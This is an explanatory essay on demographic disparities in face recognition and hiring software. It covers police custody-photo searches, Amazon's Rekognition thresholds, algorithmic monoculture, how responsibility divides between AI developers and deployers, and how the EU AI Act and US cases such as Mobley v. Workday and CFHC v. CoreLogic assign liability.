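British police plan to replace the Cognitec software that searches their custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the old and new algorithms with similar, though not identical, methods and photographs, so comparing the results comes close to an experiment in which only the model changes. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the replacement on 3,513 searches in which the database contained a photograph of the volunteer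 and 3,914 in which it did not.

Idemia's new algorithm gave every correct match a score of at least 3,981 and no wrong match a score above 3,051. At any threshold between the two, it found everyone who was in the database and returned nobody in searches for people who were not. The old software had no such gap. At a threshold of 0.8, it returned a wrong person in 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database, compared with 0.04% for white people. Replacing the model removed that disparity without changing whom the police search for or how officers check the results, which is the most direct evidence for the rival view that the disparity comes from the model itself.

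But a bad threshold brings the disparities back:

| Idemia threshold | Error measured | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (too low) | Wrong person returned | 9.1% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 3500 | Either error | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7727 (too high) | Right person missed | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

The differences by race and sex at the lowest setting could be due to chance, but the difference between Black women and Black men at the highest setting is statistically significant. Once the software makes errors, whom the police search for also affects which groups appear among the wrong candidates. At a threshold of 2010, Black women made up 29% of the top wrong candidates when the laboratory gave all six groups equal weight, and 5% when it weighted the searches by population.

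A system with a perfect score in the test could still make errors in police work. The 60 Black women account for roughly 590 of the searches for people absent from the database. If the actual false positive rate for them were 1 in 200, the test would have had about a 5% chance of finding no errors, and a higher chance if errors cluster on a few faces. Police also search a much larger database with poorer pictures, which narrows the gap between right and wrong matches and could close it.

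The Home Office says in its *Summary* of the Idemia test that there are settings with no significant demographic variation, and that it will monitor the service in use. In December 2025, its *Facial recognition technology tests* still described the old algorithm as the one all forces used and the new one as "intended to be used". In its *Summary* of the Cognitec test, the department promised operational testing of the replacement early in 2026. The police inspectorate's review that November found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces had not switched when the inspectors examined them.

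Cognitec replies that the police were running an old version of its software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police used version 5.5, released in 2020, and that the company was selling version 5.9 by the time of the laboratory's report. The false match rate for the worst-affected group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% with the algorithm Cognitec sent to NIST in 2018 to 0.5% with the one it sent in 2024. This drop does not show that the disparity narrowed, because the rates for other groups may have fallen just as fast.

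Even so, the reply weakens the contrast between model and deployment. British authorities decided how long to keep using Cognitec's software. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and never updated it before dropping it in 2025. The Home Office chose Idemia in an open competition that considered how each bidder's algorithm performed in the department's own tests. An organisation that cannot change a model may still be able to choose a better one, and Grother lists outdated algorithms as a risk buyers can manage through their contracts.

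### Why there is no single percentage

Suppose one group has 4 times the exposure of another and 3 times the false positive rate, and everything else is equal. For every wrongful harm to a member of the second group, there are 12 to an equal number of people in the first. The excess is 11, and it seems natural to ask how much of it comes from deployment and how much from the model. The answer depends on which cause one imagines removing first:

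| Order | Excess removed by equal exposure | Excess removed by equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure first | 9 (from 12 to 3) | 2 (from 3 to 1) |
| Error rates first | 3 (from 4 to 1) | 8 (from 12 to 4) |
| Average of the two | 6 | 5 |

Deployment accounts for 82% of the excess in the first row, 27% in the second and 55% in the third. The arithmetic is correct each time. If *a* is the ratio of exposures and *b* the ratio of error rates, then

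> *ab* − 1 = (*a* − 1) + (*b* − 1) + (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1).

In this example, the total excess is 11. Unequal exposure alone would produce 3 of that, and unequal error rates alone would produce 2. The other 6 occurs only because both affect the same group. Removing either cause eliminates that 6, so all of it is attributed to whichever cause is removed first.

Averaging over both orders gives each cause half of the shared part. Game theorists call this the Shapley value and use it to divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but no measurement could show that half of the shared harm belongs to the cameras and half to the software.

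Exposure is still the larger cause in this example, because equalising it alone would leave a ratio of 3, while equalising error rates alone would leave a ratio of 4. But the model also contributes to the disparity. Moving the cameras to equalise exposure without changing the software would still harm the first group three times as much.

The ranking also depends on how one groups the causes. If the factor of 4 came from twice the exposure and staff acting on false alerts twice as often, deployment as a whole would still contribute more to the disparity than the model, but the model's factor of 3 would be the largest single cause. That factor is not entirely due to the model, since the ratio of error rates changes with the threshold.

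How much of the disparity comes from the model also depends on the alternative it is compared with. A model with equal error rates would reduce the ratio from 12 to 4, whereas a model with no false positives would end these harms for both groups. The Idemia test came close to the second case. The deployer's contribution depends on the comparison in the same way, since a deployer could move its cameras to equalise exposure or switch them off.

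### Harm that no single employer can see

Each of these calculations covers a single deployer. When many organisations use the same model, the same people can lose out with all of them, a risk that researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*.

Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants from one group and 10% from another, and each qualified person applies to five employers. If each employer used a different model with these error rates, and the models' mistakes were unrelated, all five would reject about 32 in 100,000 qualified applicants from the first group and 1 in 100,000 from the second. If all five used the same model in the same way, they would all reject 20,000 in 100,000 from the first group and 10,000 in 100,000 from the second. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, as are the error rates each employer would find in its own records,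 but sharing a model concentrates the rejections on people whom all five employers turn down. Sharing also reduces the ratio between the groups from 32 to 2, so someone who looked only at the ratio would think it had made hiring fairer.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues that sharing an algorithm carries risks even when no unexpected event makes it less accurate. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested whether organisations that share parts of a system produce more similar outcomes. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more similar, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results for sharing large general-purpose models were mixed, because they depended heavily on how each user adapted the model to its task.

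The best evidence from real employers is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, which covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, from people whom pymetrics assessed with online games. The software recommended rejecting about 42% of applications on average. If every position had that rejection rate and the decisions were independent, the software would recommend rejecting about 3% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied for ten from all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The study's own baseline allows for differences between positions, and repeated rejection was more common than it predicts for every number of applications.

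They contrast this with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent. They conclude from the comparison that the excess of repeated rejections at pymetrics may come from relying on a single vendor.

The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree about who was weak. Real applicants differ, so ten employers using good but separate tests might still reject many of the same people. To isolate the effect of sharing a vendor, researchers would have to send the same real applicants through several vendors' tests and compare how much the rejections overlap.

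A simulation in the same study partly answers this objection. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But people apply for only some jobs. If applicants chose at random from the kinds of positions they might plausibly try, they would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

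*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) treats exclusion as a less serious concern than Toups and colleagues (2023) and others who have warned about it. It gives more weight to the objection that several algorithms together can provide better information than one. A shared algorithm does bring consistency, which has some value if firms would otherwise each make a different arbitrary decision.

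Employers that share a vendor can still have different disparities. Pymetrics trains models for each client, using at least 50 of the client's current staff in the role as examples of good candidates. Results for all positions combined met the American four-fifths benchmark for every racial group, but results fell below it by a statistically significant margin for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and for Asian applicants in 5.3%. Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to the positions that disadvantaged them.

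If Black and Asian applicants for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have passed. The true number may be higher, because the researchers knew the race of only about 40% of applicants. The study does not establish why positions differ. One possible reason is the employer's choice of which employees the model learns from, which is the employer's main contribution to the model.

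### When the model matters more

The model is likely to matter more when everyone passes through the system about equally often, as at an airport gate, and when scores for right and wrong answers overlap so much that no threshold can separate them. It also matters more when staff follow its output without checking. Deployment is likely to matter more when the model makes few errors or makes them evenly across groups, but the organisation applies it mostly to one group or staff correct its mistakes for some people more than others. A badly chosen prediction target can count as a problem with the model or with its deployment, depending on who chose it.

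NIST's results show how easily the main source of disparity can shift between exposure and the algorithm. Suppose a chain of shops exposes one group to face recognition 6 times as much as another, roughly the difference between Rite Aid's stores in non-white and white areas. If its algorithm confuses that group's faces 4 times as often, the ratio of harms is 24. Equal exposure would cut it to 4 and equal error rates would cut it to 6, so the chain should first change where it uses the cameras. If the algorithm confuses that group's faces 60 times as often, the ratio is 360. Equal exposure would cut it only to 60, while equal error rates would cut it to 6, so the chain should replace the software first.

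## Who should answer for unequal harm, the developer or the deployer?

A shop chain that knows whether the cameras or the software contribute more to a disparity can decide what to change first, but that does not settle who should explain the harm, pay for it or prevent the next case.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) distinguish accountability, which means stepping forward to answer for a harm, from liability, which means compensating the victim. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, they say blame requires that someone caused the harm by acting faultily. A company can therefore owe compensation without deserving blame.

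### Five grounds for holding someone responsible

Control is the most obvious basis for assigning responsibility, since people should answer for what they could have changed. In facial recognition, for example, the deployer decides where the cameras go, and the developer decides which faces to train the model on. Developers used to lose some control once they sold a product, but many now rent out AI over the internet and keep the model on their own computers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that these developers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will, yet disclaim responsibility in their contracts for what customers do with it.

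A second ground for responsibility is knowledge of the risk. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see what others in the chain are doing. The developer may not know what its customers use the model for, and the customers rarely know how the developer trained and tested it. Judging the risk to a particular group requires knowing both, and often nobody does. A rule that held people responsible only for risks they knew about would reward them for not looking. Rite Aid, for example, kept no count of its false alerts. A better test is what each party could have found out with reasonable effort.

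The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, because they would then have a reason to prevent it. Suppose 200 police forces use the same face search software, and a thorough test of its errors costs $500,000. The developer could run the test once, but if every force ran its own, they would spend $100 million in total. However, the developer would have to study 200 cities to learn whether the forces' cameras are mostly in Black neighbourhoods, whereas each force already knows where its cameras are.

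Asking who can prevent the harm most cheaply is a good way to divide duties between developer and deployer, but only once we have decided that the duties belong to them and not to the people they scan. A shopper can avoid false alerts by walking to a shop without cameras, which may cost less than retraining a model, yet few people would conclude that the shopper should bear the loss.

Profit is a reason to make both the developer and the deployer contribute, because it seems unfair for a company to keep the gains from a risky activity and leave the losses to strangers. But the developer earns fees and the retailer loses less to theft, so profit rarely helps decide which of them should answer for the harm. It is also a poor guide to who could have prevented it. The argument is weaker for public bodies, since a welfare office makes no profit from its fraud model, though taxpayers may save money.

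Ability to pay matters to the victim, who gains nothing from winning a claim against a bankrupt start-up. But it is a poor guide to blame, and if a rich developer always pays for a police force's mistakes, the force has less reason to avoid them.

These grounds conflict in the case of the medical cost scores. The hospital could have detected the racial bias easily, but the developer controlled the target and could have fixed it once for every customer. Both stood to gain if the program saved money. It is easy to say what each should have done, but not useful to ask which was responsible for the whole disparity. The hospital should have checked the scores against its records and reported the result, and the developer should have offered a different target.

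### Many hands, and the person nearest the error

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands". When many people help build a computer system, it may be impossible to isolate the contribution that caused a harm. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning makes the problem worse, because one team may choose the data, another company may supply a ready-made model, and a third may adapt it.

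They also describe how a promised error rate can become an excuse. If a developer says its system is 94% accurate and it performs as promised, the developer can treat every mistake as expected, even though people decided that a 6% error rate was acceptable. An overall rate also does not show which groups bear the errors, as with AI detectors in schools.

Developers often do not see later use as their concern. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought that preventing it was someone else's job. An engineer who built a machine translation demonstration from existing parts did not accept full responsibility for the underlying framework and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another compared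 the work to making equipment for manufacturing pipes that a customer might turn into gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

The comparison works better for a general tool than for face search software sold to police, because the developer of that software knows how it will be used. Widder and Nafus found that the engineers in their sample believed they had more control over a system's effects when it had fewer possible uses. The sample was too small and relied too heavily on personal contacts to show how common this belief is.

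If the developer blames the client and the client blames its staff, the blame falls on whoever used the system last. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology at their own expense. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, a stuck valve let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level in the reactor core, and a misleading reading from another tank led operators to shut off emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room and postponed maintenance.

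Foodstuffs explained Te Ani Solomon's ejection from a supermarket in the same way. Staff who ignore three identity documents deserve some blame, but their employer should still answer for how it trained them and whether they felt free to admit that the alert was wrong.

### Who should carry more of the burden?

Cobbe and colleagues make the best case for placing more responsibility on developers. Customers may be small companies that have no AI expertise, cannot access the model and cannot negotiate the contract. If the rules hold them responsible for how a developer trained and tested its model, they may vouch for things they cannot check while the developer escapes scrutiny. This argument is persuasive for flaws in the model, but a retailer is still responsible for where it puts its cameras.

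*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that uses the AI, but would add duties for others in the supply chain according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. It notes that some risks come from the interaction of several companies' technology and appear only once the system is in use. The deployer usually has the first chance to notice them.

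Cooper and colleagues accept that, in principle, most or all of the many parties involved in a system could be accountable. For some harms they also favour strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove fault, and they would place it on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Otherwise, they argue, society treats the harm as bad luck and leaves the victim to bear it.

These positions disagree less once we divide the system into *levers*, the separate settings and procedures that someone can change. Each has someone who controls it and someone who knows, or could cheaply learn, what it does:

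| Lever | Who controls it | Who has the information | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | Developer | Developer knows the error rates; deployer knows the use | Developer makes customers choose, or sets a default that is safe for the riskiest use it sells for |
| Permitted thresholds | Developer | Both | Developer asks what the system is for and blocks unsuitable settings |
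| Target | Usually the developer | Developer knows what the model predicts; deployer knows its real aim | Developer states the target plainly; deployer checks it against its aim for each group |
| Siting | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer estimates who is exposed and justifies the difference |
| Database | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer removes poor and outdated photographs and allows for the database's size |
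| Staff procedure | Deployer; developer designs the screen | Deployer | Deployer gives staff the time, evidence and authority to reject a result |
| Monitoring | Deployer | Deployer sees outcomes; developer can compare customers | Deployer records errors by group and reports them; developer warns other customers |
| Correction | Deployer for the person; developer for the model | Both | Deployer puts the case right; developer repairs or withdraws the model |

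The deployer chooses the threshold within the permitted range and should be able to defend that choice. When one party controls a decision and the other has the information needed to make it well, as with the target, the second has to inform the first before either can prevent the harm. Much of what goes wrong between developers and deployers is a failure to share this information.

### Amazon's default of 80%

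In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sold to police and many other customers. It compared photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, using the default threshold of 80%. Wood (2018) reports in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* that the software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members. The errors disproportionately affected members of colour, including six from the Congressional Black Caucus, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*.

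Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes a spokesperson who said that 80% was fine for photographs of hot dogs and chairs, but that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. A day later Wood, who ran Amazon's machine learning business, put the figure at 99%. Amazon repeated the test at that setting with about 30 times as many faces and reported no misidentifications.

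The ACLU answered that Amazon set one default for all customers and made no effort to ask them what they wanted the service for. Amazon's website showed an 80% threshold in an example of verifying users by their faces. The ACLU argued that, by Amazon's own account, the product was "dangerous out of the box". In June 2017 Amazon had also published instructions, written with a police customer, for searching arrest photographs with an 85% threshold.

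Amazon's repeat of the test is good evidence that the threshold caused the errors, although a count of wrong matches does not show how many correct matches the stricter threshold would miss. If the threshold was the cause, Amazon, as the developer, is responsible for the default because it chose that setting, knew the error rates, and could easily have required customers to pick a threshold themselves.

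Amazon's customer did no better. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was the only police client Amazon had acknowledged. Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017) describes its searches of 300,000 arrest photographs, which returned up to five candidates with a similarity above 50%. The office later told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Menegus observes in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined* that this weakened the argument Amazon was using against its critics. Officers never saw the scores either, according to Futurism's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. With no threshold and five candidates per search, 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database produce 5,000 innocent candidates.

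Amazon had helped to design this arrangement. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, records that an Amazon manager defended it because people reviewed every lead. A spokesman praised police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon then told police again, in published guidelines, to use a 99% threshold. Human review can justify a lower threshold in principle, but officers who cannot see the scores have no way to tell a strong candidate from a weak one. The sheriff's office should answer for hiding the scores, and Amazon for helping to build a system that went against its own advice.

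Amazon's software shows that a developer can do more than give advice. For searches with a photograph, the default match threshold is still 80%, and customers can choose any value from 0 to 100, according to *SearchFacesByImage*, technical documentation from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. For live video, the software raises any value below 80 to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*. Amazon could set a higher minimum for riskier uses if it knew which customers had them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. Amazon has also taken the strongest step available to a developer by suspending police use of its face matching in criminal investigations. The suspension does not cover searches for missing people, Computer Weekly reports.

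Deployers would still have a duty to test even if the default were strict. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a guide to the service as of October 2024, reports an outside laboratory's results for six groups defined by skin tone and sex. At a threshold of 95, the worst group had about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 300,000 photographs for someone who is absent would return at least one wrong person about 30% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The laboratory used sharp, well-lit pictures, which a deployer may not have. The developer can publish the rate per comparison, but only the deployer knows the size of its database and the quality of its photographs.

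Wood, quoted in AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, proposed settling the dispute by having the government specify the confidence level that police must use. A public rule would stop developer and deployer from blaming each other's choices. But a single number would be too lax for some databases and too strict for others, so a better rule would cap the rate of false matches in each group and let the police find a threshold that stays under that cap.

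### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

One objection to dividing duties between several organisations is that sharing responsibility can dilute it until no single actor is answerable, as *No One to Blame* (2026) argues. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. It links this to poor records and a lack of common standards, which make it hard to find where the failure occurred.

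The objection holds against a vague duty on everyone to be fair, but it is much weaker when each duty belongs to a named organisation. The deployer has failed if nobody estimated who walks past the cameras, whatever the quality of the software. The developer has also failed if nobody told customers that the model makes more errors on older Black women, even if a customer used it carefully. We can establish either failure without first working out what share of the disparity it caused, which may have no single answer.

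Compensation also needs a rule for cases where the victim may not be able to tell whose failure caused the harm. Under joint liability, someone wrongly arrested could claim the whole loss from either organisation, which could then recover the other's share. Suppose the loss is $100,000, the developer's fair share is $30,000, and the developer is bankrupt. If each organisation owed only its own share, the victim would lose $30,000, which the police force would have to pay under joint liability. This is hard on the force, but it chose the supplier and could have insisted on insurance, while the person it arrested had no say in either decision. The rule works only if the developer's standard contract cannot cancel the force's right to recover the developer's share.

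Compensating individuals will still not correct a disparity. Cooper and colleagues ask whether an organisation should answer only to the person harmed by an error or to the whole group that faced a higher risk. A wrongly arrested woman can prove that the match was false, but her case alone cannot show that the software fails more often for women like her. Only records of many cases can show that, so the deployer should also answer to someone who can inspect those records, such as a regulator.

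### Can small and public bodies afford these duties?

Strict duties could deter the deployers least able to meet them from using AI. Suppose the checks cost €50,000 a year. A city that screens 50,000 people pays €1 per person, while a town that screens 500 pays €100. The town may give up a useful system, or buy from the largest developer because that developer supplies the paperwork. The difference in cost makes this plausible, but how often it happens is an open question.

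Exempting small deployers would shift the burden to the people their systems wrongly flag, and a small police force can jail the wrong person as easily as a large one. It makes more sense to scale the duties to the severity of the harm and the number of people exposed. A school that uses software to sort its photo archive would then have little to do, while a village police force that uses it to search for suspects would have a lot.

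Deployers can also share expensive work such as testing. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police software served every force that searches the national database, so no force had to pay for its own test. Developers could supply tools that record errors by group. Each deployer would then be left with the questions that only it can answer, such as whom it scans and what its staff do next. Most of these questions cost little to ask.

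Some organizations still won't be able to afford to check a system properly. That is a reason not to use the system on people, unless the organization's existing process is worse. A city that returns to biased caseworkers, as Amsterdam did, should still have to measure wrongful investigations by group. Otherwise it could avoid that duty by giving up the software.

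## How do laws and courts divide responsibility now?

Two kinds of law apply when an AI system harms one group more than another. Safety and product rules set requirements for developers and deployers before any harm occurs. Discrimination law lets people challenge the result, even when nobody meant to discriminate. When a rule that treats everyone alike does more damage to one group without good reason, American lawyers call it *disparate impact* and Europeans call it *indirect discrimination*. Most disputes about thresholds would be of this kind, since few deployers choose a setting to hurt anyone.

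### What the EU asks of each side

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out separate duties for developers, which it calls providers, and for deployers. Its main rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include face recognition at a distance, hiring software and tools that assess welfare claims:

| Matter | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify foreseeable risks and reduce them | In some cases, assess before first use which groups the system may harm |
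| Instructions | State the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups | Follow the instructions |
| Data | Check the training and test data for bias | Make sure that any data it feeds in are relevant and representative |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can understand and override it | Give the task to trained staff with the authority to do so |
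| After the sale | Monitor performance and correct faults | Monitor use, keep logs for at least six months and report risks |

None of these duties determines who chooses the threshold. A deployer's freedom to set it depends largely on the developer's instructions. If they allow any setting from 0 to 100, a deployer can choose a reckless one and still comply with them.

The only deployers that have to assess which groups may be harmed are public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that score credit or price life and health insurance. A supermarket with face recognition is exempt, but two trained people would have to confirm each match separately before anyone acted on it. A similar check failed to protect Te Ani Solomon in New Zealand. Member states can exempt the police from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate.

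Under the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use. An employer that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may take on those duties. A modification is substantial if the developer did not foresee it in the original assessment and it changes the system's purpose or affects its compliance with the Act. Moving a decision threshold within the range the developer tested would not count, but moving it far outside that range might.

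Almost none of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons.

An exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A developer that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards, and neither it nor its customers take on the high-risk duties unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private deployers have no such deadline. A shop chain could buy an older model in 2031 and set any threshold it liked, because changing the threshold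 presumably doesn't count as a significant design change.

The same regulation recognizes that deployers' actions can cause bias. It allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but states that they have no obligation to look for it. If a deployer becomes a provider, the original developer must give it documentation, a description of known failures and technical access. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a term in a chatbot's contract could therefore have all of a provider's duties without a right to the information needed to meet them.

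Under the AI Act, regulators will be able to fine a deployer that breaks its duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but a person who was wrongly flagged can only complain to the regulator. The Act does not compensate victims, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. They have to prove that the software was defective and caused their loss, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so someone who loses a job or a flat because of a biased score has no claim under it.

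In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under data protection law, the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision about people when it calculated scores that lenders relied on heavily. Under that reasoning, a company that only sells scores can be responsible for the decision. American courts are divided on a similar question.

### Does the vendor decide, or its customer?

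The FTC's action over Rite Aid's face recognition, which the company settled in December 2023, placed all the responsibility on the deployer. The FTC used its general power to stop unfair business practices, so it did not need a law on AI. It alleged that Rite Aid never asked either of its two vendors how accurate their software was, did not test it before or after installing it, and did not require staff to report false matches. The settlement bans Rite Aid from using such technology for five years. If the company uses it after that, it must tell people when it adds them to a watchlist, answer complaints in writing and stop if it cannot control the risks.

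Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. Winters (2024) explains in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* that this remedy is meant to stop a business from continuing to profit from models built with data it obtained illegally. The announced terms include no money for the shoppers whom staff wrongly accused, and the complaint did not target the vendors. Because Rite Aid settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right.

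*Mobley v. Workday* is about whether the vendor can be liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and got none. Some rejections came within moments or in the middle of the night, so he concluded that software had made them. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

American employment law mostly applies to employers and their agents. In 2024, the federal court in northern California found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which could make the company their agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. The court warned that distinguishing software from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in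 the National Law Review.

In May 2025 the court let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday objected that there might be hundreds of millions of them. Judge Rita Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," according to HR Dive. Her reasoning fits cases against a vendor whose software serves many employers, because no single employer could see the whole pattern.

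Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin went further on 22 June 2026, rejecting Workday's argument that its liability under California's employment law must depend on that of its customers. An agent is directly liable for its own part in screening applicants. The law can also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from California. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's late claim of bias against Asian Americans and a new theory based on how Workday hires its own staff.

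On 6 July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling that federal age law protects job applicants from disparate impact, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held that the law does not give applicants this protection, so that part of the case may not survive a later appeal. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Workday calls the claims false and says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

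That defence succeeded for another vendor in February 2026. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, to live with her in a Connecticut apartment building. The landlord, WinnResidential, screened Mikhail with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and the landlord turned Mikhail down. The record was a shoplifting charge that had never led to a conviction and was later withdrawn. Fourteen months after the refusal, Mikhail moved in.

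Arroyo and a housing charity argued that screening by criminal record has a disparate impact on Hispanic and Black applicants. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that housing discrimination law can apply to a vendor, but only if the vendor directly caused the refusal to rent, not if it could merely foresee it. WinnResidential chose which offences counted, how many years back to search and which staff saw the full record. It hid the details from the local manager, who therefore could not follow the on-screen advice to check whether the record was relevant.

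Arroyo replied that CoreLogic could have offered fewer options, for example by leaving out charges that never led to a conviction. The court answered that supplying lawful information does not break housing law, and that making vendors restrict it would extend liability too far. The ruling gives vendors a reason to offer broad settings and disclaim responsibility for what customers choose. CrimSAFE let landlords search for convictions up to 99 years back, and under the court's rule, knowing that some landlords would do so would not make CoreLogic liable.

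WinnResidential told Connecticut's human rights commission that it did not know the details of the criminal record because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Each company pointed to the other as responsible, but Arroyo still received some remedy because WinnResidential settled.

The two cases do not necessarily conflict. CoreLogic matched records against criteria that the landlord had set, whereas Mobley alleges that Workday's software itself scores and rejects people. The cases were also at different stages, since Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, while the appeals court was reviewing the findings of a ten-day trial. Most of the systems described so far fall between the two, because the developer's model produces a score and the deployer decides what score leads to action. Neither ruling settles who is responsible under that arrangement.

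Proving a case may be as hard as finding the right defendant. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 order in which a judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. The judge treated the tests as confidential legal material because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results. The plaintiffs will have to show the disparity in some other way, even though Workday has already tested for it.

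### Washington retreats and Colorado rewrites its law

Federal agencies used to support such plaintiffs. The Justice Department backed the tenants against CoreLogic in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, backed Mobley. An April 2025 executive order quoted by Chang (2026) makes it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directs agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC has also deleted the guidance on bias in hiring algorithms it had cited in support of Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

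An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so people like Mobley can still sue. But they have lost the support of the federal government, which could investigate employers and bring cases at its own expense. The order's stated objection is that fear of lawsuits forces employers to balance their workforce by race. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* contrasts the federal retreat with New York and New Jersey, which recently strengthened their disparate impact rules.

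State AI laws have also come under federal pressure. In December 2025 the president told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* describes Colorado's 2024 law as a prime target. The law would have required developers and deployers to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

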